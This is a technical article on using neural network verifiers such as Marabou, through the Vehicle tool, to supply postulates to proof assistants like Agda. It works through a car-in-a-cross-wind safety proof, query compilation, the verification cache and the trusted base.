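# Importing neural network verifier results into proof assistants as postulates

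## Proof assistants, neural network verifiers and three ways to use an outside result

A person can use a proof assistant to prove a theorem about a whole system, such as a car or a drug pump, and take one step of the proof from a neural network verifier. A proof assistant is a program in which a person builds a formal proof that a small core program checks. Examples are Agda, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A neural network verifier, such as Marabou, automatically decides whether a trained network has a given property. In the simplest version, the verifier reports that the network has the property, and the proof assistant treats this result as a postulate, a statement accepted without proof.

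Neither proof assistants nor neural network verifiers can do the whole job alone. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vehicle* that the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled up to millions. Size is one obstacle, and another is that proof assistants work best on things that can be divided into meaningful parts. A programmer can prove one fact about a sorting routine and another about the code that calls it, but the numbers inside a trained network have no separate meanings to prove facts about.

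Some automatic tools analyse a network together with its physical surroundings. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that these tools usually give guarantees only up to a fixed time limit and slow down quickly as the system or the time span grows. Proving that a car never leaves the road, with no time limit, calls for induction, which is routine in a proof assistant. Connecting proof assistants to neural network verifiers has had less attention than the verifiers themselves. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the field has put efficient algorithms first and treated support from programming languages as secondary or unimportant.

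### What a kernel checks

In a proof assistant, the user defines the concepts and supplies the proofs, and the machine checks them, as Barendregt and Wiedijk describe in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. A component called the kernel does the checking. It has a short list of rules (for example, from A and "A implies B", conclude B) and accepts a proof only if every step is an instance of one of them. The user types the steps or runs a tactic, a program outside the kernel that searches for them. Mistakes in a tactic do little harm because the kernel rejects invalid steps.

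*Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (Harrison, 1994) traces this design to Edinburgh LCF, a system by Robin Milner and others. In LCF, theorems are values of a protected data type, which code can obtain only by calling the rules of inference. HOL and Coq descend from LCF, and Isabelle refines the same idea. Agda has no separate small kernel and relies on its whole type checker to check proofs.

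All this shows that a statement follows from the rules. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) uses the term "machine-checked proof" for a derivation in a given formal system, and says he is "talking about derivability, not about truth". Postulates widen the gap between derivability and truth. A postulate (Agda's word; Rocq and Imandra say axiom) is a statement that the user declares and the kernel accepts without proof. Many respectable Rocq proofs use one, such as the law that every statement or its negation holds. But each postulate adds to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proved theorem to be true of the real system. Even without postulates, the trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler and computer that run it, and the definitions in the theorem's statement.

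In the usual logics, if a development's postulates contradict each other, every statement becomes provable in it. Suppose a file declares a function f without defining it, and postulates that f(x) < 1 for every x and that f(0) > 2. Then 2 < f(0) < 1, so 2 < 1. Any standard library contains a proof that 2 < 1 is false, so the file now proves a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel will accept a two-line proof that the car never leaves the road, and another that it always does, because each step follows the rules of the logic.

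Postulates can also be wrong without contradicting anything. If the file keeps only the first postulate, and the real program that f stands for returns 5 on some input, the file is still consistent, but theorems that rest on the postulate may be false of the real program.

Rocq, Agda and Isabelle each give readers a way to check for unproved assumptions behind a theorem. In Rocq, the command Print Assumptions, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by lemmas in other files. If there are none, it prints "Closed under the global context". With the option --safe, Agda rejects any file that contains a postulate or imports a file without the same option, but it doesn't list the postulates a theorem depends on. Isabelle has oracles, functions that return a theorem without a derivation by the kernel. It records the oracle's name in the theorem's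 history, and the command thm_oracles prints the names. This command doesn't list plain axioms, so a reader has to look for those separately.

An author can also avoid postulating the doubtful statement by making it a hypothesis of the theorem. The theorem "If the network has this property, the car stays on the road" passes all of these tests, but leaves the reader to establish that the network has the property.

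### What a verifier does

A verifier, often called a solver, treats a network as a set of constraints between inputs and outputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier writes these steps as equations and adds the negation of the property to form a query, then searches for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints.

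A small example is a network with one input x and one ReLU, which computes a = 2x − 1, then h = max(0, a), then the output y = 3h − 1. The property is that y < 2.5 whenever x lies between 0 and 1, so the query consists of the three equations, the range for x, and the negated property y ≥ 2.5. The verifier can settle it by splitting on the ReLU. If a is negative, then h = 0 and y = −1, which is below 2.5. Otherwise h = a and y = 6x − 4, so y ≥ 2.5 would require x ≥ 13/12, which is out of range. No input satisfies the query, so the verifier reports that the property holds. If the property were y < 1.5 instead, the input x = 0.95 would give y = 1.7, and the verifier could return that input as a counterexample.

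Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a practical verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) describe tools that encode the network as mostly linear constraints and give them to linear solvers, which branch on the non-linear parts. Other tools use abstract interpretation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs.

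A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verdict is that it holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every query within its scope. Pushing ranges through a network is sound but not complete. For example, a network might compute max(0, x) in two separate neurons and output the difference, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, range tracking puts each neuron between 0 and 1 and therefore the output between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that the output stays below 0.5. The abstract interpretation tools are incomplete so that they can handle larger networks, and some recent variants recover completeness by splitting into cases when the ranges are too loose.

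An incomplete verifier may leave the user without a theorem that might have been provable, but an unsound one can introduce a false postulate. Unsoundness is also harder to notice. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, and the proof about the car relies on that verdict.

SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true, have long had a problem with the same imbalance. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that a negative answer has no such obvious witness. Negative answers without supporting evidence proved so unreliable that the annual SAT competition has required certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013. A certificate is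 data that a solver outputs so that a separate program can check its answer.

### Splitting the proof in two

Write N for the network, S for the conventional software around it, and W for a model of the physical world, so that the whole system is W(S(N)). Let Φ be the system property, such as "the car never leaves the road", and ψ the network property, a statement about the network alone. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) split the proof of Φ(W(S(N))) like this:

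ψ(N)  ∧  ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The left half is a query for a verifier about the network N with its specific weights. The right half is a theorem for a proof assistant about every function f that has the property ψ. Taking f to be N and combining the two halves gives Φ(W(S(N))). Since the weights do not appear in the right half, the proof assistant can treat the network as an opaque function that has a name and a type but cannot be run. The length of the proof does not depend on the size of the network, and after retraining only the left half must be verified again.

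Choosing ψ takes skill because it must be strong enough for the system proof to succeed, weak enough for a trained network to satisfy, and simple enough for some verifier to accept as a query.

Real networks usually take rescaled inputs without units, whereas a statement about a road is in metres. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) therefore use three lemmas. The first shows that the system is safe with any function on physical quantities that has a suitable property. The second shows that any network with a matching property on the rescaled numbers gives such a function when combined with the rescaling. The third shows that the actual network has the matching property. Daggitt and colleagues argue that neither proof assistants nor verifiers are well suited to the second lemma, and call the lack of a practical method for proving it the embedding gap.

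The two halves of the proof also have to be joined. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) know of only one earlier attempt at this kind of proof, by Teuber and colleagues, who used NCubeV to verify the network and KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix physical motion with software, for the rest. They joined the two results with pen and paper. Their guarantee had no time limit, but no program checked that both tools had used the same ψ.

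### Believe, check or redo

The question of how a proof assistant should treat an outside answer first came up in the 1990s, over algebra. Harrison and Laurent Théry linked the proof assistant HOL to Maple, a computer algebra system. Harrison lists three options for HOL: trust Maple's results completely, trust them partially and tag the theorem, or trust nothing and check. He had reason to be cautious, since both Maple and Mathematica gave 0 for the integral of 1/√(x²) from −1 to 1, although the function is positive wherever it is defined and the area under it is infinite.

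Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, separate the search for a solution from the checking of it. In one example, Maple computes the integral of sin³u from 0 to t as −⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔. HOL checks this answer by differentiating it, which is routine compared with integrating, but the result does not visibly simplify to sin³t. With x for sin t and y for cos t, HOL still has to show that −⅓(2xy² − x³) + ⅔x − x³ is zero. It sends this expression back to Maple, which factorises it as −⅔x(y² + x² − 1). HOL confirms the factorisation by multiplying out, then finishes the proof using x² + y² = 1. Because HOL checks both of Maple's results, the proof does not rely on Maple being correct.

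A proof assistant can accept an outside program's result without checking it, check a certificate from the program, or redo the computation itself. According to *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* (2011), Barendregt and Barendsen called these approaches accepting, skeptical and autarkic (self-sufficient). SMT solvers, which automatically solve logical and arithmetic constraints, provide precedents for using outside results.

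**Checking.** SMTCoq is a plug-in that connects Coq to outside solvers. *SMTCoq*, the paper that presents the tool, lists the SAT solver ZChaff and the SMT solvers veriT and CVC4. The solver outputs a certificate along with its verdict, and a checker written in Coq's own language takes the formula f and the certificate c and returns true or false. The developers proved in Coq that, for every f and c, if the checker returns true, then the Coq statement that f stands for is valid. A bug in the solver can therefore make a check fail, but it cannot make Coq accept a false statement. Keller's *Certification of SMT proof witnesses in the Coq proof assistant* (2011) lists the trusted base as the Coq kernel and the parser for SMT-LIB2, the standard file format for SMT problems. The parser must be trusted because misreading a file would lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

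Some certificates are much smaller than a solver's trace. Beeson (2016), in *Mixing Computations and Proofs*, distinguishes cases where a witness is enough. For example, a divisor shows that a large number is not prime, regardless of how the divisor was found. A counterexample to a network property is also a witness. A verdict that no counterexample exists needs longer evidence, which Marabou can produce as certificates for a checker verified in Imandra.

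**Redoing.** The decision procedure can be written in the proof assistant's own language, proved correct and run there. *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* counts Coq's omega tactic as autarkic, or self-contained. The tactic covers linear arithmetic on whole numbers, which SMT solvers also handle. Redoing is justified by what Barendregt named the Poincaré principle. If a verified computation turns 2 + 2 into 4, then a proof of A(4) is also a proof of A(2 + 2). Beeson gives the example of a lemma from Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Its proof takes two logical steps, where a longhand proof would go through more than 20 million cases, and Coq needed an hour to check it.

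Users who want more speed can export the verified procedure to an ordinary programming language, but then they also trust the export, the compiler and the operating system, which Beeson calls "a minor scandal". A longer overview of the plug-in, also titled *SMTCoq*, adds that verifying an implementation freezes it, because any serious improvement means redoing most of the proof. That would be a serious drawback for neural network verifiers, whose designers are still changing the algorithms. Work inside a proof assistant alone had reached at most a few hundred neurons.

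**Believing** an outside answer means accepting it without requiring any proof. The proof assistant PVS has done this for many years, for instance with answers from the SMT solver Yices. The trusted base then includes the whole solver and the translation of the question into the solver's input. Beeson defends this approach by pointing out that the proof checker may have a bug too. But a kernel is small and runs on every proof, while a solver is large and some of its code may run on very few problems.

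Beeson considers belief too dangerous for most computer algebra systems, because they lose track of assumptions. Dividing both sides of an equation by c is valid only if c is not zero, and a system that drops this condition can reach a false conclusion even if its code has no bugs. His teaching program, MathXpert, does keep track of assumptions, and he holds that the only risk in believing its results is a programming error. A neural network verifier is closer to MathXpert than to Maple, because its query has a definite meaning and includes the conditions. A wrong "holds" therefore comes from a fault in the program or its arithmetic, and how far to believe the verifier depends on how often such faults occur. Vehicle relies on this kind of belief. Its compiler produces both Marabou's queries and the proof assistant's statement from a specification written in the Vehicle language, and Marabou's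 verdict becomes the postulate.

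## From a Vehicle specification to an Agda theorem about a car in a cross-wind

The standard example in the papers on Vehicle is a car on a straight road in a shifting cross-wind. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore published the problem in 1990, with a proof that an ordinary control program keeps the car on the road. In the paper that introduced Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with a neural network and proved a modified version of the theorem in Agda. The mathematics is school algebra, so a reader can follow every step by hand except the verifier's.

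### The car and the wind

The road is 6 metres wide with its centre line at 0, so the car is on the road as long as its sideways position lies between −3 and 3. Time advances in steps. The model keeps four numbers: the wind speed, the car's position across the road, its velocity across the road, and the latest reading from a sensor that measures the position. All four start at 0. At every step the outside world supplies two more numbers, a wind shift of at most 1 in either direction and a sensor error of at most 0.25 in either direction. The model then updates its state in this order:

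```
new wind speed = wind speed + wind shift
new position   = position + velocity + new wind speed
new reading    = new position + sensor error
new velocity   = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)
```

The controller receives the two latest readings and returns a change in velocity. It has no input for the wind speed or the true position. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) let the wind speed and the car's velocity grow without limit to keep the model simple. The wind pushes the car sideways as if it were a second velocity.

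Suppose the wind strengthens by 1 at every step and the sensor is perfect. With a controller that always returns 0, the car is at position 1, then 3, then 6, which is off the road. A better controller returns the previous reading minus twice the current one. Its output is −2 at the first step and −1 at every step after that, and the car stays at position 1 however strong the wind becomes.

In Agda, the developers collect the wind shifts and sensor errors in a list, with one entry per step. A function called finalState runs the model through the list and returns the state at the end. The system property Φ is then a short statement:

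```
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

For every list xs whose entries are all within the limits of 1 and 0.25, the car is on the road in the final state. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers any number of time steps.

### What the controller has to guarantee

The proof goes by induction over the list, and the induction works only if the controller behaves well enough. Let x be the current reading, y the previous one and c the controller's output. At the next step the car moves by its new velocity plus the new wind speed. The velocity is the old velocity plus c, and the wind speed is the current wind speed plus the next shift. But the old velocity plus the current wind speed is exactly the distance that the car has just moved, which is its current position minus its previous one. Therefore

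next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) + c + (next wind shift).

The wind speed and the velocity have dropped out of the equation, which is why a controller can cope without measuring either. It has only readings to work with, though, and each reading is a position plus an error. Writing r for c + 2x − y and replacing the positions with readings gives

next position = r + (next wind shift) − 2·(current error) + (previous error).

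The last three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size. If r stays strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 from the centre line. The car is still on the road, and its next reading is less than 3.25 from zero, so the same argument applies again one step later. The controller therefore has to satisfy this condition:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

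This is the network property ψ. Three facts, carried from step to step, are enough for the induction: the car is on the road, the latest reading is within 0.25 of the true position, and the car would be less than 2 from the centre at the next step if the wind did not shift. All three hold at the start, when all values are 0. A wind shift adds at most 1 to the distance from the centre, so the car stays within 3. The condition on the controller then restores the bound of 2, because 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.

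By the same calculation, if the road has half-width H, the wind shifts by up to D and the sensor errs by up to E, the controller may deviate from y − 2x by H − D − 3E. On this road, a sensor error of up to two thirds of a metre would use up the whole margin, and with a larger one no network could satisfy a property of this form. This is a small example of the difficulty of choosing ψ. The designer can loosen the condition on the network only with a wider road, a steadier wind or a better sensor.

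A network can satisfy the property by approximating y − 2x to within 1.25. This formula equals −x − (x − y), where the first term brings the car back to the centre and the second cancels the drift of the last step. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) concede that the task is "hardly very challenging" for a network. They suggest adding goals such as waypoints to pass through or regions to avoid. The safety theorem would stay the same, but the network would need more inputs and the harder task would justify using one.

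### The specification

Vehicle has its own small language for stating network properties. With shorter names than in the published versions, the car's specification looks like this:

```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]

now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Input -> Output

rescale : Input -> Input
rescale x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

inRange : Input -> Bool
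inRange x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

withinMargin : Input -> Bool
withinMargin x =
  -1.25 < controller (rescale x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! now) - (x ! before) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . inRange x => withinMargin x
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, here either the two readings or the single output. The exclamation mark selects an entry, so x ! now is the current reading. The line marked @network gives only the controller's name and type. The controller's weights stay in an ONNX file, which the user passes to Vehicle on the command line. The line marked @property is the statement to verify, and the other definitions make it readable. The sizes in the types let Vehicle catch some mistakes early. For example, x ! 2 would be an error because x has only entries 0 and 1.

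Specifications can also declare parameters, for numbers the author does not know yet, and datasets, for collections too big to write out. The user supplies their values later.

The function rescale converts readings in metres to the network's scale. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) map positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The conditions in the specification are still in metres, so an engineer who knows about cars but not machine learning can check them. The 2022 version had no rescaling.

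Two other specification languages existed when Vehicle appeared. Socrates requires users to define the network's internal structure again inside the specification, and it mostly covers robustness, the property that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. The DNNV toolbox's language is an untyped extension of Python, which Daggitt and colleagues (2022) considered hard to connect to a proof assistant.

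An author could instead define both the network and its property inside the proof assistant, as many tools that link SMT solvers to proof assistants do for formulas. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) argue that this is infeasible for realistic networks. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported three. If the input is an image, even translating the property into constraints may be too much work for a proof assistant. Proof assistants also have no connection to the libraries used to train networks.

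Vehicle uses the same specification for training. It turns a property into a function that returns a number measuring how false the property is, and training adjusts the weights to lower this number. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives one scheme for computing it. True is 0 and false is 1, the value of "or" is the product of the values of its two parts, and the value of "and" is their sum minus their product. A network trained this way may still break the property, so the user has to verify the network afterwards. The car's controller did not need this kind of training.

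### From the specification to two queries

A user starts verification with a command such as

```
vehicle verify -s car.vcl -n controller:car.onnx -v Marabou -c car-cache
```

which names the specification, the network file, the verifier and a place to store the result. Vehicle first reads the ONNX file and checks that the network has the type that the specification declares, with two inputs and one output.

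The compiler then substitutes the definitions into the property and replaces the list x by its two entries. Writing x and y for the two readings, as in the derivation, this leaves a single statement: for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < controller((x + 4)/8, (y + 4)/8) + 2x − y < 1.25.

The compiler negates this statement so that Marabou can search for a counterexample. A pair of readings is a counterexample if both are in range and r is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. All the constraints in a query must hold together, so a single query cannot express this "or". The compiler therefore writes two queries, a low-side query for r ≤ −1.25 and a high-side query for r ≥ 1.25. The property holds only if neither query has a solution.

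In both queries the network appears as a function, whereas Marabou works with a network's inputs and outputs as separate variables. The compiler replaces the call to the controller with an output variable y0, and equates the call's arguments with input variables x0 and x1:

x0 = (x + 4)/8 and x1 = (y + 4)/8.

The readings x and y belong to the specification and mean nothing to Marabou, so they have to go. Solving the two equations gives x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes the range from 0.75/8 = 0.09375 to 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The expression r = c + 2x − y becomes

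y0 + 2(8·x0 − 4) − (8·x1 − 4) = 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 − 4.

Setting this to at most −1.25 and moving the 4 across gives the low-side query, and setting it to at least 1.25 and changing the signs gives the high-side query:

| Query | Violated margin | Constraint on the network's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Low side | r ≤ −1.25 | 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75 |
| High side | r ≥ 1.25 | −16·x0 + 8·x1 − y0 ≤ −5.25 |

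Both queries also contain the limits 0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625. These are the numbers in Daggitt's slides, so the hand calculation agrees with the compiler. According to the slides, nobody wants to write such queries by hand. A typo in 5.25 would be hard to spot, because neither the 1.25 of the specification nor the 3 of the road appears anywhere in the query.

The property requires r to be strictly less than 1.25, so a value of exactly 1.25 violates it. The query, which negates the property, therefore uses "at least" instead of "more than".

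Suppose a badly trained network returns −1.5 when the current reading is 2 and the previous one is 1. Then r = −1.5 + 4 − 1 = 1.5, which is too large. In the network's units the readings are 0.75 and 0.625, and the left side of the high-side constraint is −12 + 5 + 1.5 = −5.5, which is below −5.25, so Marabou could return these numbers as a solution. Vehicle would convert them back to metres and report a counterexample with readings of 2 and 1. In the model, this output could put the car off the road. If the sensor read 0.25 too low now and 0.25 too high before, and the wind then shifted by 1, the car would be at 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.25.

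Eliminating the specification's own variables is the hardest part of the compilation. The 2022 compiler could eliminate a variable only when it stood alone as an input to the network. For a property such as f(v + 2) ≤ 0 it stopped with an error, although the equation x0 = v + 2 is easy to solve for v, so it would have rejected the rescaled car specification too. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe a compiler that solves equations by Gaussian elimination and eliminates any remaining variables by Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

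Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable by comparing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. For example, a property might concern f(a + b) for a and b between 0 and 1. The network has one input, x0 = a + b, and substituting a = x0 − b gives b the lower bounds 0 and x0 − 1 and the upper bounds 1 and x0. A suitable b exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, which simplifies to 0 ≤ x0 ≤ 2, so the query needs neither a nor b.

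Vehicle cannot translate some specifications. It rejects a property that multiplies two inputs together, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and one of the form "for every x there is a y", because Marabou only searches for solutions. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) mention specifications of more than 300 lines, where a bare error message would do little to help a user find the product that caused the rejection. Vehicle runs its type-checker a second time with rules that track whether each expression is linear, and uses the result to explain where the problem arose.

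The form of these queries is another reason for using Marabou. The constraint 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75 involves both the inputs and the output. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) explain that solvers based on abstract interpretation or interval arithmetic can handle only questions about which region of outputs a region of inputs maps to. Limiting the output alone would not be enough for the car, because the right change in velocity depends on its position.

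### Marabou's answer in 2022

For their first run, Daggitt and colleagues built a controller in TensorFlow with three densely connected layers and over 20,000 nodes. Its weights were all non-zero and distinct. Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. The paper compares this with Coq formalisations that used networks of 10 or 20 nodes, and claims an improvement of three orders of magnitude over earlier proofs about systems with a neural network in proof assistants.

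Both figures are historical, and they need to be compared with some care because the Coq developments represented their networks inside the proof assistant, while Agda had only the name of the car's controller. Marabou handled the extra size. Daggitt and colleagues also call the network's size "complete overkill" for the problem, and a formula with two terms would have been enough.

The small number of inputs probably also made the search easier. Each ReLU in a first layer switches between its two cases along a straight line in the square of possible readings, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 20,000 lines this is about 200 million, far fewer than the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations that 20,000 independent switches would allow. Later layers add more pieces, but a network of the same size with hundreds of inputs could have far more. So the run shows that the connection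 between the tools works with a network too large for Agda to hold, but not that Marabou can verify any network with 20,000 nodes in 20 seconds.

### The generated Agda file

Once Marabou has settled both queries, the user exports the result:

```
vehicle export -t Agda -c car-cache -o CarSpec.agda
```

Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial chapter, goes through the same two steps for a version of the car without rescaling. The export command produces an Agda module that contains the definitions from the specification, translated one by one. Leaving out those definitions, and with the shorter names used above, the important part is:

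```
postulate controller : Input → Output

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → InRange x → WithinMargin x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "car-cache" }
```

The controller is a postulate, so Agda treats it as an opaque network and cannot run it. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2022) and the Vehicle manual's page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant), this limitation could be removed, since Agda could in principle call a program that runs the ONNX file. The manual adds that this would probably be a significant undertaking.

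In Vehicle, safe has type Bool, as if a procedure could compute whether it is true. The Agda version does not use Bool, because Agda has no procedure for deciding a statement about infinitely many readings and a function it cannot run. In Agda, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. The compiler therefore turns the conditions InRange and WithinMargin into types, and safe becomes a function that takes readings x and a proof that they are in range, and returns a proof that the controller's response is within the margin.

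Not every true-or-false expression can become a type in this way, because Agda must be able to compute the condition of an "if". In the 2022 language, the user had to write Prop for the type of a property and Bool for the type of an ordinary condition. Later versions use only Bool, and the compiler works out which expressions should become types and which should stay computable.

The exported file also uses rationals, writing 3.25 as 13/4 and 1.25 as 5/4, because the Agda standard library has no standard type of real numbers. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2026), this is sound as long as the network contains no operations such as tanh, which can turn a rational input into an irrational output.

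The proof of `safe` comes from `checkSpecification`, a macro that Agda runs while checking the file to fill in a piece of the code. The macro, called `checkVehicleProperty` in the 2022 version, runs Vehicle as an external program, so the file must enable Agda's `--allow-exec` option. The keyword `abstract` hides the proof from the rest of the development, so other files can use the statement of `safe` but cannot depend on how the macro proved it.

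Like the controller, safe is an assumption, although it is not declared with the word "postulate". Agda's rules cannot prove it for a controller without a definition, because some functions of the same type violate the property. For instance, a controller that always returns 0 gives r = 3.25 when both readings are 3.25. The term the macro supplies must therefore rest on something that Agda has not proved.

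To finish the car theorem, the developer imports this file into the one that contains the model. The model needs a controller that takes readings in metres, so the developer defines it as the postulated function applied to the rescaled readings. The rescaling must be the same one that appears in `safe`, and since Vehicle exports that function too, the developer can reuse it. The developer then splits the condition |x| ≤ 3.25 into −3.25 ≤ x and x ≤ 3.25 to match `InRange`. After this, `safe` proves the condition on the controller, and the induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors gives the theorem. Agda's type-checker checks all of these steps in the ordinary way, except the one that the macro fills in.

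### The verification cache

Daggitt and colleagues (2022) decided against having the macro call Marabou directly because Agda users recheck a file as they write it, often several times a minute, and cannot work on it during a check. Even a 20-second wait each time would be a nuisance, and verifying a large network can take hours or days.

Vehicle therefore runs Marabou once, when the user calls the `verify` command, and writes the outcome to the verification cache. When Agda reaches the macro, the macro runs `vehicle validate`, which reads the cache and does not start Marabou.

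The cache stores the queries as a tree. Each leaf is a query, and each branch records whether the queries below it are combined with "and" or "or". The tree for the car example has only one branch, an "or" with the low-side and high-side queries as its leaves, because a solution to either would be a counterexample. Vehicle calls Marabou on each leaf, stores the answer there, and uses the answers to determine whether the property holds.

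Next to the tree, Vehicle stores the location and hash of every network and dataset file it used. A hash is a short string computed from the whole content of a file, so changing even one weight will in practice change the hash. The `validate` command recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the stored ones. If they match and the stored verdict is that the property holds, the macro succeeds and Agda accepts `safe`.

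Suppose an engineer retrains the car's controller and saves it under the same file name. The next time Agda runs the macro, the hashes differ and the proof fails, as it should, because Marabou has not checked the new weights. The failure may not appear in the same session, because Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes. The engineer then runs the verify command again, and if the new network violates the specification, Vehicle reports a pair of readings, in metres, that cause the violation.

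According to the Vehicle manual, exporting without the --cache option turns every property in the specification into a postulate. The generated file declares safe as a postulate, with no macro, so Agda accepts it whether or not anyone has run Marabou. This lets a developer check whether a proposed network property is strong enough for the system proof before spending time on training. The finished theorem looks the same in Agda, but no hash connects it to a network file, so Agda would accept it even if the car used the controller that always returns 0.

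## What has to be right for the car theorem to be true

Agda checks the induction over the wind shifts and sensor errors, and that part of the proof depends only on Agda's type checker and the model of the car. The core of the proof assistant does not check the network property `safe`, so the user has to trust Vehicle and the verifier, as Daggitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge. In practice, this means trusting the code that reads the ONNX file, Vehicle's compiler, Marabou, the match between exact and floating-point arithmetic, the verification cache and the exported Agda file. A fault in any of these can make `safe` false for the network that steers the car.

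### What a false verdict does to the logic

If Marabou wrongly reports that a network has the property, this does not introduce a contradiction into Agda. The development assumes only the controller's type and the property `safe`, which some functions do satisfy. One is y − 2x, which makes r zero everywhere and becomes −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4 in the rescaled units of the exported file. A developer could define the controller by this formula, prove `safe` with school algebra, and recheck the rest of the development unchanged. That version would contain no postulates, so any contradiction in it would be a fault in Agda itself.

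The car theorem therefore still holds for every controller that satisfies ψ, but it does not apply to the network on disk. Nothing in Agda shows this, because only the macro connects the postulated controller to the file.

It is worse if no function satisfies ψ. Suppose the author swaps the two limits of the margin and writes 1.25 < r < −1.25. Two readings of 0 are in range, so `safe` gives 1.25 < r and r < −1.25, hence 1.25 < −1.25. From this contradiction, anyone can prove any statement, including the car theorem. A working verifier would catch the mistake, since every pair of readings in range is a counterexample. But an author who exports without a cache, to try out a property before training a network, gets the postulate without a verdict from the verifier.

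Two properties can also contradict each other even if each is reasonable alone. Suppose the specification also requires the controller's output to be at least 0 for all readings in range. When x is 3.25 and y is −3.25, ψ requires an output within 1.25 of −9.75, so the output must be negative. An author can rule out such contradictions by defining one function in Agda and proving that it has all the postulated properties.

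Daggitt and colleagues (2026) intend Agda to be able to run the network through a macro called `callNetwork`, although their exported car file still postulates the controller. If Agda could run the network, a false verdict could produce a contradiction. The badly trained network from the earlier example returns −1.5 for readings of 2 and 1, so Agda would compute r = 1.5, while `safe` would prove r < 1.25. Rounding could also produce a contradiction, without any fault in Marabou, if the exact value of r were just below 1.25 and the computed value came out as 1.25. However, a developer could also test `safe` on sample readings and might find the error.

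Postulates can already contradict computed values in the case of parameters. According to the Vehicle manual, the export writes parameter values into the generated file. If a parameter k is −1 and the specification contains the property 0 < k, an export without a cache defines k as −1 and postulates that k is positive.

### The compiler

The compiler's output is sound only if the absence of solutions to Marabou's queries implies the Agda statement.

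An example from Daggitt and colleagues (2022) shows how small an error could break this. They print the car's property as it looks after the compiler has substituted all the definitions, and the condition on the readings is

```
(3.25 <= p0 <= -3.25) and (3.25 <= p1 <= -3.25)
```

No number is both at least 3.25 and at most −3.25, so this range is empty. If the compiler had sent it to Marabou, neither query could have had a solution for any network. Marabou would have correctly reported no counterexample, even for a controller that always returns 0, and Agda would have accepted `safe` with the proper range of −3.25 to 3.25.

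The reversed range appears in all three intermediate forms the paper prints. It is a misprint, because the Marabou queries in the same paper start with x0 ≥ −3.25 and x0 ≤ 3.25, and the exported Agda file also has the limits in the right order.

Another slip is in one intermediate form, which negates the property as r < −1.25 or r > 1.25. The correct negation is r ≤ −1.25 or r ≥ 1.25, and the next form has the right inequalities. A query with the strict inequalities would accept a network for which r is exactly 1.25 at some reading. ψ would then be false, but the car would still be safe, since its next position would be at most 3 metres from the centre line.

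An empty range in the specification itself would be much easier to find. The exported Agda file would contain the same empty range, and the developer could not finish the induction because `safe` would not apply to any reading. The system proof therefore tests whether the specification is strong enough, but it does not detect errors in the translation to queries.

An error in the translation to Agda could also go unnoticed. Suppose the compiler dropped a pair of brackets and exported the rescaling as x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8. A reading of 2 would become 2.5 instead of 0.75. The developer reuses the exported rescaling in the model of the car, so the induction would still succeed. The theorem would then describe a car whose software adds 0.5 to every reading, while the real car and Marabou's check would use the correct rescaling.

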